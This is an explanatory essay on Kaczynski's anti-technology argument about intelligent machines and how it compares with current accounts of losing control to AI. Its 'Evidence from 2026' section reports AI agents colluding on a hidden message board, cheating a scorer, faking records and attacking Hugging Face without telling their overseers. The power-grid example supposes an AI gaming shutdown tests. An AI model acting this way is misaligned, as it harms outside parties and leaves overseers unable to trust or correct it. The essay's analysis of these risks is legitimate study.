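# Kaczynski's anti-technology argument in debates about AI risk and AI safety

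## What Kaczynski argued about intelligent machines

Theodore Kaczynski (1942–2023), whom newspapers called the Unabomber, was an American mathematician who killed three people and injured 23 with bombs between 1978 and 1995. He wanted to bring down modern technology altogether and explained why in *Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995), an essay of about 35,000 words usually called the manifesto. Paragraphs 171 to 179 deal with what may happen if computer scientists build machines more capable than people. They give an early, compact account of what AI safety researchers, who try to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, now call loss of control, in which humans can no longer direct or stop the AI systems that shape their future. Writers on artificial intelligence have quoted these paragraphs for more than 25 years, some because they find merit in the reasoning and others to discredit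 people who worry about AI.

Kaczynski entered Harvard at 16, earned a doctorate in mathematics at the University of Michigan and became the youngest professor the University of California, Berkeley had ever hired, according to *One Lesson To Learn From Ted Kaczynski* (2023). He resigned after two years and moved to a cabin without electricity or running water near Lincoln, Montana. His bombs targeted scientists and leaders in the technology industries, according to *The Unabomber's Ethics*, a philosophy paper on his ideas. In 1995 he offered to end the bombings if a newspaper printed his manifesto, signed "FC" for "Freedom Club". Two papers agreed, as The New York Times reported in *Times and The Washington Post Grant Mail Bomber's Demand* (1995), and the text came out that September. The FBI hoped the text would help identify its author, writes Sagar (2026) in *Ted Kaczynski's deadly rationalism*,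 and it did when Kaczynski's sister-in-law guessed who had written it and his brother reported him. Federal agents arrested Kaczynski in 1996. He was later sentenced to life without parole, according to EBSCO's *Theodore Kaczynski*, and died in prison in 2023.

### The argument of paragraphs 171 to 179

Kaczynski begins by supposing that industrial society survives the next several decades and gets its faults under control. Elsewhere he gives the period as 40 to 100 years, which from 1995 means roughly 2035 to 2095. He does not forecast that intelligent machines will arrive. He postulates them, and deals separately with the possibility that they never come. With the paragraph numbers in brackets, the argument runs as follows:

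1. Computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people, so that no human effort is necessary (172).
2. Either people let the machines make their own decisions without oversight, or some humans keep control (172).
3. As society grows more complex and machines grow more intelligent, people delegate more and more decisions to them, because the results are better (173).
4. Eventually the decisions that keep the system running become too complex for humans to make intelligently, and the machines are in effective control (173).
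5. By then people depend on the machines so heavily that switching them off "would amount to suicide" (173).
6. If humans do keep control, a tiny elite holds it and everyone else becomes superfluous (174).
7. If AI research fails, people still work, but their tasks grow narrower and the system needs them to be more docile (175).
8. Mixtures are possible, for instance one in which machines do the important work and people keep busy with trivial jobs (176).
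9. No plausible outcome is better than these (177).
10. It would therefore be better to get rid of the whole system (179).

Premises 3 to 5 describe a drift into dependence, which Kaczynski offers as a reply to the objection that the human race would never be foolish enough to give machines all the power. He answers that nobody has to be foolish, because each act of delegation makes sense when the machine really does decide better, and nobody ever decides how much to delegate in total. In paragraph 173 he expressly denies making two more familiar claims, that people would choose to turn power over and that the machines would "willfully seize power". The drift requires no ambition or malice in the machines. Kaczynski declines to say what they would do once in control, because he thinks it "impossible to guess how such machines might behave". He objects to humanity being at their mercy, whether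 or not they treated it well.

Kaczynski saw the same mechanism in other technologies. In paragraph 156 he imagines a treatment that relieves psychological stress and has no side effects. Many people take it, and the general level of stress falls. The system can then put more pressure on everyone, so more people take the treatment, until hardly anyone can cope without it, even though no law requires it. He thought something like this had already happened with television and other mass entertainment. In paragraph 159 he adds that the public would resist technological control if it came all at once, but not when it comes through a long sequence of small advances.

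Premise 4 is the weakest step because Kaczynski moves from decisions that humans cannot make to decisions that humans cannot control. A patient who could never have designed a drug can still refuse it, and a government can check a forecast it could not have produced. If people can test what machines decide, or swap one system for another, they may depend on machines in general and still direct them. Kaczynski discusses only one form of control here, the off switch. His point about it is good, and he may have a partial answer on the other forms, since testing requires people who understand the subject, and people tend to lose skills they no longer use. But he does not make that argument in paragraph 173, so he leaves the step from dependence to "effective control" unsupported.

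If humans instead keep control of the machines, Kaczynski expects ordinary people to run their own cars and personal computers while a tiny elite runs the large systems. In his view this was already true in 1995, but the elite would gain better techniques for controlling the masses and no longer need their labour. A ruthless elite might exterminate them. A humane one might use propaganda or biological techniques to lower the birth rate until most of humanity died out. An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" might look after everyone's physical needs, supply wholesome hobbies and give "treatment" to the dissatisfied.

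Kaczynski objects even to rule by the soft-hearted liberals, which many readers would accept, because of what he calls the power process. He thinks humans have a need, probably biological, to have goals, work towards them and reach at least some of them. Most people also need some autonomy in doing so. In paragraph 34 he argues that a man who could have anything by wishing for it would enjoy himself at first, then grow bored and demoralised. Machines that did everything better than people would put the whole species in that position. The elite would then have to engineer people not to mind. Kaczynski admits that the engineered people might be happy, but he says they would not be free and compares them to domestic animals.

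Kaczynski also expects a bad outcome if AI research fails. Machines would still take over the simpler tasks, so less able workers would find no jobs, while the rest would need ever more training and have to be ever more reliable and conforming, like "cells of a giant organism". In a mixed case, where machines do most of the important work, people would shine each other's shoes, drive each other around in taxis and wait on each other's tables. He calls this fate for the human race "thoroughly contemptible" and expects many people to turn to drugs, crime or cults instead.

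In paragraph 177 Kaczynski concedes that his list of outcomes is incomplete, but he can imagine no plausible outcome that is more palatable. He draws his conclusion in paragraph 179, which is a single sentence: "It would be better to dump the whole stinking system and take the consequences." He had already described some of the consequences in paragraph 167, where he writes that a sudden breakdown would kill many people because the world can no longer feed its population without advanced technology. He argues that revolutionaries could only topple a system that was already failing, and that an earlier collapse would be smaller. He also doubts that the system's survival would cause less suffering than its breakdown. But much of his argument depends on his statement that freedom and dignity matter more, to "many of us", than a long life or the avoidance of pain. This is a value judgement, which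 a reader could reject even while accepting everything in paragraph 173.

### Why he ruled out reform

Someone persuaded by these forecasts might still want governments to regulate intelligent machines, or to ban them and keep other technology. Kaczynski needs two further premises to conclude that industrial society should be destroyed, and he states both outside the paragraphs on the future.

Kaczynski argues that industrial society is beyond reform. In paragraph 2 he writes that there is "no way of reforming or modifying the system" that would stop it from depriving people of dignity and autonomy. He also makes the inseparability claim, that people cannot keep the good parts of modern technology without the bad. In paragraph 200 he warns fellow revolutionaries that modern technology is "a unified, tightly organized system", so anyone who tries to retain some of it ends up retaining most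 of it. If the revolutionaries also wanted social justice, they would need central organisation to enforce it, and that would require fast transport and communications and all the technology behind them. They would also need modern agriculture and manufacturing to feed and clothe the poor. A few lines later he compares humanity to an alcoholic who sits in front of a barrel of wine and plans to take one little drink.

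The social justice example shows that keeping any worthwhile technology means keeping the technologies it relies on, but not that a society with railways, antibiotics and telephones must go on to build machines that can outthink people. For that claim, Kaczynski relies on the gradual process described above, in which every step looks beneficial and refusal becomes impractical, and on rivalry between states. In paragraph 195 he calls nationalism "a great promoter of technology". These are claims about how people and governments behave, and they may hold for some technologies but not others. *The Unabomber's Ethics* concludes that the theory as a whole relies on several "highly implausible philosophical premises". The paper still takes some of the worries about technology seriously, and points out that prominent defenders of human enhancement, including the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Julian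 Savulescu, have come to share a few of them.

### How technologists came to read the passage

The passage reached the computer industry through Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who looked forward to intelligent machines. Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, told the story in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), published in the magazine *Wired*. He met Kurzweil in a hotel bar during a conference in the autumn of 1998, and Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which predicted that humans would come close to immortality by merging with robotic technology. Under the heading "The New Luddite Challenge", an allusion to the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, the book quoted a long passage about a future run by machines and identified Kaczynski as its author only on the next page.

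One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend, the computer scientist David Gelernter, and Joy felt that he could easily have been the next target. He called Kaczynski's actions murderous and, in his view, criminally insane. Yet he also wrote that calling Kaczynski a Luddite "does not dismiss his argument", and that he saw "some merit in the reasoning in this single passage". He began handing the book to friends and watching how they reacted when they discovered whose words they had just read. His article, published in April 2000, proposed relinquishment, which meant abandoning research on certain dangerous technologies.

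The passage Joy quoted in *Wired* corresponds to paragraphs 172 to 174 and ends with humans reduced to the status of domestic animals. It includes the drift into dependence and the all-powerful elite, but not the futures in which AI fails, the claim that technology's good and bad parts are inseparable, or the call to dump the system. Without those parts, it reads like a warning an engineer might give. Joy treated it as a case of unintended consequences, like the overuse of antibiotics, which has bred resistant bacteria. That reading is milder than what Kaczynski meant, because doctors who notice resistance can prescribe less, while the people in paragraph 173 depend on machines too much to change course.

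Joy found support for the passage in the work of a more respectable author, the leading robotics researcher Hans Moravec. Moravec had written that in a completely free market, robots would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford to live. He compared this to the fate of South America's marsupials after North American mammals crossed the isthmus of Panama, though he thought governments could use taxes to support people in style, perhaps for a long time. Moravec described humans losing power through competition with robots, while Kaczynski thought they would lose it by relying on machines for convenience. Joy also took his worries to the computer designer Danny Hillis, who said of Kurzweil's vision of people merging with robots that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Hillis seemed at peace with this, but Kaczynski thought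 nobody would resist because the change would be gradual.

### What he wrote after 1995

Kaczynski kept writing in prison. The University of Michigan holds letters from the years after his arrest, according to Encyc's *Theodore John Kaczynski*. His 2008 collection, *The Road to Revolution*, contains about ninety pages of letters to David Skrbina and shorter letters to others. His 2016 book, *Anti-Tech Revolution*, discusses competition among what he called self-propagating systems, such as companies and states, which tend to promote their own survival and spread.

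One of Kaczynski's letters, which predicted that AI would lead to the demise of human-centred mathematics, drew wide attention only after his death. According to Sagar, the letter by "Uncle Ted" went viral because of this prediction in the same week that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was announced. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced the proof on November 20, 2026, and had found it with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Volunteers who maintain the proof-checking language Lean and its mathematics library verified the proof, as Mowshowitz reported in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

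Sagar does not quote the letter, date it or name its recipient, and his article alone cannot establish that it is genuine. A prediction from the late 1990s would be far more impressive than one from 2020. Kaczynski did discuss mathematics in his *Letter to M. K.*, where he says he avoided applied mathematics because it would have helped the technological society he hated, and that pure mathematics "was only a game". But that passage is about whether mathematics has a purpose, not whether machines will take it over, and nothing in Sagar's article connects it with the letter that went viral. The letter to M. K. is also hard to date, because an online copy is dated 2017 but the 2008 collection already includes a letter to M. K.

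If Sagar's summary of the prediction is accurate, it is too early to call it right. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* (2026) leans towards Kaczynski's side, arguing that mathematicians have always come up with new conjectures while struggling with old ones, and that a machine that settles questions on an industrial scale may end the struggle. The article also reports that others soon cut the proof to 300,000 lines of Lean, and then to as few as 76,000, and that leading mathematicians are starting to understand it. So people could confirm a result before they understood it, even though none of them had managed to produce it. Kaczynski passed over this possibility in paragraph 173. They could do this because a program can check a proof line by line, but few of the decisions that keep a society running can be checked that way.

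## How his argument compares with present accounts of losing control to AI

Kaczynski thought humans would lose control of machines by relying on them too much. Researchers who worry about AI today mostly describe two other paths. One is gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over economies, states and cultures as AI replaces the people those systems needed. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues set out this path in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). The other is an AI takeover, in which AI systems with goals their makers did not intend seize power. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute predict a takeover in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

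The table compares the paths. To align an AI with its user means to make it reliably pursue what that user wants.

| | Drift into dependence | Gradual disempowerment | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | People, who delegate decisions because machines decide better | Companies, governments and consumers, under pressure from competitors | AI systems |
| Must any AI have bad goals? | No | No, according to Kulveit and colleagues, though critics disagree | Yes, or at least goals that take no account of people |
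| Would aligning each AI with its user help? | Partly: users could ask for warnings, but they would still depend on the machines | Disputed | Yes, although a human user could still seize power |

The takeover argument requires the most assumptions about the machines. According to *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the two argue that an AI smarter than humans at everything could destroy humanity, that it would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect, and that every existing plan to prevent this will fail. The AI would not have to hate anyone; it might just want to use the oxygen in the atmosphere for another purpose. The reviewer accepts that such an AI could kill everyone, but complains that the book barely defends its assumption that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that answers questions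 honestly and has no long-term goals of its own. Kaczynski does not need this assumption, because even an AI that only answered questions could leave people unable to manage without it.

### Why institutions might stop serving people

Kulveit and colleagues ask why economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also need people, since companies need workers, governments need taxpayers, and a culture that left its members unable to support themselves would die out with them. AI that did the work better or more cheaply would remove this need, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people's deliberate influence to weaken as a result.

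A government that lives on taxes from wages, for example, has a reason to educate workers, keep them healthy and listen to their complaints. If most of its revenue came from taxes on AI profits, it would lose little by ignoring its citizens. It could also use AI to shape public opinion, making it harder for them to organise. Citizens might vote for laws to protect their jobs, but companies that profited from replacing workers would spend some of those profits on influencing politicians and the public, and the resulting laws would make them richer still. Managers and officials who refused to take part would lose out to rivals who did. All of this could happen without any AI wanting power or conspiring with other AIs.

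In paragraph 173, Kaczynski explains why people would hand over decisions but not why the result would harm them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it would because institutions that don't need people will gradually stop looking after them. They also explain that strong competition might keep people delegating even if they saw the danger. Publishing a total of everything people had delegated might therefore change nothing.

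Paragraph 174 comes closer to the 2025 paper, because in it the fate of the masses depends on whether the elite still needs their labour. The paper applies the same idea to whole economies and states instead of a ruling class. The main difference is that Kaczynski leaves the elite in charge, while Kulveit and colleagues think politicians and owners could lose control as well. They mention neither Kaczynski nor Joy in the summary of their argument. The resemblance does not show that they borrowed from him, because the idea that rulers look after the people they need is much older than the manifesto.

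### Whether people would notice and resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for including only feedback that makes matters worse. People who lose their jobs or autonomy also organise against whatever caused the loss. Jedlička cites the Luddites of 1811–1812, the farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830–1834, and the recent strikes over AI in the creative industries. Many workers threatened by AI are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were. Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, Europe and China, which have very different laws and institutions, so a loss of influence that is both global and permanent looks unlikely.

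The same criticism applies to Kaczynski, who assumed that the public would not resist a long series of small steps. But resistance can fail, and Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived. Jedlička also imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" who would defend AI politically because their livelihoods depend on it. If the opposition became strong only once a country could not function without AI, it would face the choice Kaczynski describes in paragraph 173, between keeping the machines and something like suicide. Jedlička therefore gives good reasons to expect conflict and uneven progress, but weaker ones to expect that the people being replaced would win.

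*Gradual Disempowerment* has a bigger problem in explaining how the most powerful humans would lose their power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on it, accepts that most people might lose theirs. They would no longer earn wages, but a small fraction of humans would still own capital and receive the income. If AI systems earned wages too, competition between easily copied AIs might drive those wages down to subsistence, and governments could tax whatever was left. The heads of the leading governments and AI companies, perhaps a few dozen people, would still hold their positions. If their AIs were aligned, these leaders could ask them whether they were about to lose control, get a truthful answer and agree to change course. The notes conclude that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few humans holding most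 of the power. They rate the loss of power by all humans, despite successful alignment, as about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe due to misalignment.

This objection is persuasive about who would end up in control, which would be something like the tiny elite of paragraph 174. It is less convincing as a reason to relax. Governments have had detailed scientific warnings about climate change for decades and have acted on them slowly, partly because each wants the others to bear the cost. A leader who received a truthful warning about AI might still worry that a rival would not slow down. The notes also describe how the advice itself could fail, because people might come to prefer AIs that flatter them and play down the danger, and treat warnings from users of more truthful AIs as attacks on their own status. An AI that did exactly what such users wanted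 would be aligned with them but would not help them avoid the danger.

The notes also question whether handing over decisions is bad. Humans are often selfish and incompetent, and aligned AI might govern better, so refusing to hand over control "could be a grave mistake". Kaczynski would have rejected handing over control even if the AI governed perfectly, because he thought people need to pursue goals through their own efforts. Someone who cares mainly about how well people live has less reason to object.

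### A power grid in four stages

An invented example of a power company that hands its decisions to AI step by step can show when switching the AI off would become too disruptive. The percentages are the share of normal demand the company could still meet in the days after it switched the AI off.

1. The AI forecasts demand, and human operators decide which power stations to run. Without the AI they would go back to older forecasts, at slightly higher cost (100%).
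2. The AI decides which power stations to run, and the operators can overrule it. They rarely do, because it is usually right. They could take over again, provided they have stayed in practice (95%).
3. The company dismisses most of the operators and rebuilds the grid around the AI. It closes spare power stations and relies on millions of home batteries and electric cars, which the AI adjusts faster than people could (50%).
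4. The AI also plans repairs and directs the restart after a blackout. Hospitals and waterworks have given up their own generators because the supply has been so reliable. If the company switched the AI off, people would die (10%).

The AI already makes the decisions at stage 2, so the company loses control of individual decisions before shutdown becomes too costly at stage 3. Kaczynski treats these as parts of a single process. Stage 3 differs from stage 2 because the company gets rid of the alternatives, which it could decide not to do. The AI need not become any more capable.

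Several measures would break the chain at that point. Operators could run the grid by hand for a few days each year to keep up their skills. Engineers could write a simpler control program for the batteries and test it on the live grid. The company could keep some of its spare power stations. Before the company handed over anything more to the AI, a regulator could also require it to switch the AI off and show that it could still meet 90% of demand. That rule would allow stage 2 but forbid stage 3.

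These precautions cost money, so a company that skipped them could sell electricity for less. If customers chose the cheapest supplier, careful companies would shrink until a regulator required every company to take the same precautions. Kulveit and colleagues describe this kind of competition. The precautions would also be less reliable against an AI that tried to stay in control, since it might behave well during the tests or falsify the results. Engineers would need a fallback that the AI could not access.

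### Competition and collapse in *Anti-Tech Revolution*

Kaczynski made competition among self-propagating systems, such as companies and states, central to his argument in *Anti-Tech Revolution* (2016). The economist Robin Hanson, in *Kaczynski's Collapse Theory*, quotes the main argument at length. It has five steps:

1. Self-propagating systems compete, and in the short term natural selection favours those that pursue immediate advantage with little regard for later consequences.
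2. These systems come to depend on the larger system around them. Selection works against any that "waste" resources on preparing for its breakdown.
3. The limits of transport and communication used to confine each system to one region. Those limits have largely gone, so a small number of global systems now hold most of the power.
4. The world has also become tightly coupled, which means that a breakdown in one part spreads quickly to the others.
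5. Global systems that fight for immediate power with modern technology will therefore push conditions on Earth so far outside their earlier limits that complex life has almost no chance of survival.

Kaczynski thought this might explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of other civilisations. On this account, they all destroyed themselves. In 1995 he had claimed that an early collapse would do less damage than a late one. By 2016 the argument had led him to think that an early collapse was the only way for any humans to survive.

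The first two steps closely resemble the AI race argument, which holds that companies and countries cut back on safety because they expect less careful rivals to overtake them. Safety work corresponds to the preparation that brings no competitive advantage. But people who worry about a race usually think that a law or treaty that binds all competitors would help. Kaczynski ruled this out because a coalition with worldwide influence would itself be a global self-propagating system. He also argued that nobody can rationally control how a society develops. John Jacobi, a former associate of Kaczynski, considers that argument irrefutable in his review of *Anti-Tech Revolution*, but points out that it contradicts the rest of the book, in which Kaczynski gives revolutionaries rules for changing society according to a plan.

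Hanson calls it crazy to think that competitors cannot spare the resources to prepare for rare disasters, since most large competing systems spend a lot on doing so, as power companies do when they pay for spare capacity. Hanson also notes that events in one part of the world have affected the rest for centuries, yet the world economy has never shrunk by half. Total collapse would require at least thirty halvings, which would reduce a population of eight billion to about seven people. Hanson thinks the theory should be easy to test on small systems of competitors, but knows of no tests that support it. If the theory were true, dividing the world into a dozen mostly isolated regions would be a better remedy than destroying civilisation.

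The record of the world economy is weaker evidence about technologies that did not exist for most of that period. An engineered disease could also cause many of the thirty halvings at once, rather than one at a time. But Kaczynski claimed that collapse was nearly certain, which takes much more than a possible cause to establish. Hanson's figures do not count against gradual disempowerment or a takeover, since the economy could keep growing in both while people lost control of it. Kaczynski's 2016 theory differs from both on this point, because he expected complex machine systems to perish along with everything else.

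### Evidence from 2026

The best evidence about takeover comes from July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI. About 1,200 agents were working on hacking exercises in separate environments. They set up an unauthorised message board and used it to help each other cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some agreed to end their own runs early to gather information for the rest. More than 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of what an agent had done, although these looked like small tests and were easy to spot. Only a handful of agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did, according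 to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking another company.

The incident supports two claims in the takeover argument: that AI systems can acquire aims their developers did not intend, and that large numbers of them can cooperate to pursue those aims. It does not show that the agents wanted power. Greenblatt reports that their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it, and that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) similarly found that agents routinely deceived or overreached on hard tasks, but it reported no known case, outside artificial scenarios, of an agent taking egregious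 actions to gain long-term power. OpenAI was also able to deactivate the main model afterwards. However, the investigators examined only one week of activity and could not question that model.

The investigators' own working methods are evidence of the drift into dependence. They had about 1,300 transcripts and little time, so they had AI do much of the reading. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was responsible for roughly 5% of the activity under investigation. When a copy of their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, appeared on the forum LessWrong, commenters pointed to its footnotes, which put the cost of the AI work at about $400,000. The footnotes also describe an AI analyst that failed to make clear that another agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive, though the investigators saw no sign that it had done so on purpose. They had delegated for a sensible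 reason, as people do in paragraph 173 of Kaczynski's manifesto, but they were only at stage 2 in the power grid comparison, since they could still check the work and caught the mistake.

There is much less evidence for gradual disempowerment, though the idea has become well known. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) introduced it to a general audience in October. In December, Marshall's *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty* (2026), published in *Time*, warned that the world was approaching a point where key decisions could pass from humans to machines. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations with AI assistants for harms such as distortion of users' beliefs, values or actions. These harms bear more directly on individual dependence, and the paper notes that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without many of them.

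A Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of more than 20 companies comes closer to the economic part of the theory. It found employees moving into supervisory roles, according to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026). The article describes the wider loss of influence as a possible future, not a measured outcome. People who supervise AI have delegated some of their work, which fits the drift into dependence, but their employers still need them. To support gradual disempowerment, researchers would have to show that workers or citizens were losing bargaining power because employers and governments could now do without them.

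## Whether worry about AI is neo-Luddism

Neo-Luddism is opposition to modern technology, and people who want faster AI progress often use the word as an insult. Supporters of effective accelerationism, a movement that opposes slowing AI down, even regard effective altruism as "the second coming of Ted Kaczynski", according to *Shouldn’t charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?* in The New Atlantis. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many worry about AI.

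The charge of neo-Luddism conflates three claims about AI safety advocates: that they share Kaczynski's diagnosis of where technology is heading, his values, and his remedy of destroying industrial society. Someone could accept the diagnosis but reject his values and remedy.

### The critics' case

When Kaczynski died in 2023, Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past fears of new technology, noted that his scenarios would sound familiar to anyone following the current debate about AI. It accepted that he may have identified some real problems, but called it dangerous to take his views on AI seriously, because "technological stasis is almost never the answer". It said he was right about pollution, for example, but wrong to oppose technologies that could reduce it, such as nuclear power. It argued that too much regulation of AI could likewise leave the most powerful systems with the elite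 he feared. The newsletter also noted that Jeremy Rifkin's book *The End of Work*, published in the same year as the manifesto, had predicted mass unemployment, yet 28 years later more people had jobs than ever.

The employment record is weak evidence because the machines of those 28 years could do only some of what people do, while Kaczynski asked what would happen once machines did everything better. The point about regulation is stronger, though it depends on the rule. A licence that only the largest companies could afford would help the elite, but a limit on those companies' own models would not. The nuclear example shows that opposing all technology is a mistake, not that every technology is worth having. A reader replied in the comments that people could do without progress in a few exceptionally dangerous technologies, such as nuclear weapons, and keep the rest.

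Sagar puts the charge more sharply, writing that something has gone seriously wrong with a worldview that is "only a few premises away from that of the Unabomber". *UnHerd*, the magazine that published the essay, lists AI, effective altruism and rationalism among its subjects. The remark reflects a reasonable worry that someone who already accepts most of an argument for a terrible conclusion may need only a small change of mind to accept all of it.

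But the number of premises matters less than which ones they are. Two people may agree that a factory is poisoning a river, that the owner knows and that children are falling ill. One of them sues and the other plants a bomb, although they disagree only about what they may do to stop it. Kaczynski's case for destroying industrial society needs at least these premises:

- People could lose control of machines that are more capable than they are.
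- No reform could prevent this.
- People cannot give up the dangerous technology and keep the rest.
- Freedom and dignity matter more than the lives that a collapse would cost.

To justify his bombings, Kaczynski also needed to believe that killing people for the cause was permissible. Anyone who campaigns for a law or treaty on AI accepts something like the first premise but has to reject the next two, or the campaign would be pointless. People who have given up on laws and treaties are the ones to worry about.

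Joy had already answered the cruder form of the charge in 2000, when he wrote that calling Kaczynski a Luddite did not dismiss his argument. Whether a claim about machines is true does not depend on who makes it. For the same reason, Kaczynski's admirers cannot treat his notoriety or his mathematical talent as a reason to believe him.

### Who shares the diagnosis

Some technologists share part of Kaczynski's view. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, discussed him in an interview summarised in Blaze Media's *'Uncle Ted' Kaczynski?* Hammond acknowledges the risks of rapid innovation and criticises optimists who measure progress only by today's high living standards. In his view, Kaczynski's mistake was to think that people could force themselves backwards. Hammond sees "many degrees of freedom" in how people design technology and which future they choose.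 Blaze Media calls Kaczynski "prescient", but it quotes nothing that strong from Hammond.

Many people who work on AI safety worry that AI could kill everyone. Kaczynski expected a drift into dependence and made no such forecast. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, agreed that AI could kill all humans and put the chance above 10% within ten years. Samuel Marks, who leads its work on overseeing AI systems, said more senior employees tended to be more concerned, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

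The writer Andrew Doyle expected many people to compare Coxon to the Luddites and called the comparison flawed, partly because Coxon was almost certainly right about how worried people in the industry were. Doyle also pointed out that Coxon had helped to train models at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Although Coxon could still be wrong about extinction, such experience makes hostility to technology an unlikely explanation for the worry, particularly for Hubinger and Marks, who were still working at Anthropic when they spoke.

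People can also want limits on AI companies without accepting any of this. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, dismisses the labs' belief in superintelligence as an ideological commitment. He still wants someone to intervene, because he finds it absurd that employees would risk a catastrophe for a vision of the future. He says he is not asking anyone to abandon AI research, and that innovation could continue once the labs changed their behavior.

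### Whether they share his values

The philosopher Ole Martin Moen argues in *The Unabomber's Ethics* that Kaczynski's conclusion depends on values he never states or defends. Kaczynski counts the harm technology does but not the harm people suffer without it. He leaves out, for instance, that average life expectancy has more than doubled since the late 18th century, thanks to technologies such as sewers, vaccines and artificial fertiliser.

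Moen attributes this to a double standard rather than carelessness. In paragraph 69 of the manifesto, Kaczynski concedes that "primitive man" was powerless against disease but says he could accept the risk stoically. Moen asks why people today could not accept the problems of industrial society in the same way. Kaczynski answers that disease is part of nature and no one's fault, whereas modern threats are imposed by other people. That difference would matter if he were assigning blame, but he was comparing how well people live. The same double standard explains why he worried about power plants failing but not about the rains failing, and why he objected to bureaucracies but not to oppressive tribes. He would not even credit industrial society with leaving people free to live in the wild, as he had done, because he thought an opportunity granted by society keeps people "on a leash".

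People with these values have almost nothing to lose by destroying industrial society. Moen compares their attitude to that of a prisoner in a concentration camp, who should try to escape even if the attempt will probably fail, because everything good is outside.

Moen's other main objection is to Kaczynski's forecast that unless people returned to pre-industrial life, they would face either extinction or something like Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, in which a comfortable population has lost its freedom. Moen finds no argument that these are the only possibilities, and notes that Kaczynski himself thought no society could predict its own behaviour for long. This summary is slightly too simple, since the manifesto also covers futures in which AI research fails. The objection still holds, because Kaczynski's only reason for ruling out a better future was that he could not imagine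 a plausible one.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Julian Savulescu share some of Kaczynski's worries. Bostrom thinks that an arms race could produce powerful AI before anyone knows how to handle it. Savulescu, writing with Ingmar Persson, argues that human psychology evolved for small tribes with spears and cannot cope with modern weapons. Both also think technology could give people longer and better lives, so they recommend more research on threats to human survival, stronger institutions and closer international cooperation. Savulescu also recommends more surveillance and "moral enhancement", which means using social or biological methods to make people more cooperative. Kaczynski would have seen moral enhancement as another way of engineering people to fit the system.

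Joy comes closer to Kaczynski on what makes people happy. Joy wrote that people need meaningful challenges, which resembles Kaczynski's power process, and he doubted that endless economic growth would provide them. But he also wrote that the Industrial Revolution had improved everyone's life immeasurably, and he welcomed rice engineered to contain vitamin A, if scientists developed it carefully.

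Critics can also turn Moen's objection against AI safety advocates, because people would die during a delay from diseases that better AI might have cured. Someone who takes those deaths seriously can compare them with the risk from AI. About 60 million of the world's roughly eight billion people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths from its first day, which is the assumption most favorable to the critics. A one-year pause would then result in 60 million deaths, or 0.75% of humanity. It would save more lives than were lost if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9%. Nobody knows whether a year would achieve that, and the calculation ignores future generations and the difficulty of enforcing a pause. The comparison would have meant little to Kaczynski, who did not judge technology by the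 number of lives it saved.

### Joy's relinquishment and Kurzweil's answer

Joy and Kurzweil were the first to argue at length over whether people could give up some of the technologies in Kaczynski's forecast and keep others. Joy worried about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, which manipulates matter at the scale of atoms. Each could produce things that copy themselves, so a single accident or attack might spread without limit. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large facilities, but he expected that knowledge alone would be enough to misuse the new technologies. He concluded that defences against them would be at least as dangerous, so he saw relinquishing the technologies as the only option left.

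Joy's precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries, followed by the international conventions on biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. The United States had realised that such weapons were hard to create but easy to copy, so developing them would only add to the threats it faced. Joy admitted that the new technologies would be harder to control because companies were developing them for profit. Inspectors would need access to commercial secrets on an unprecedented scale, and scientists would need a code of ethics and the courage to report violations. The precedent is less encouraging than he suggested, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme.

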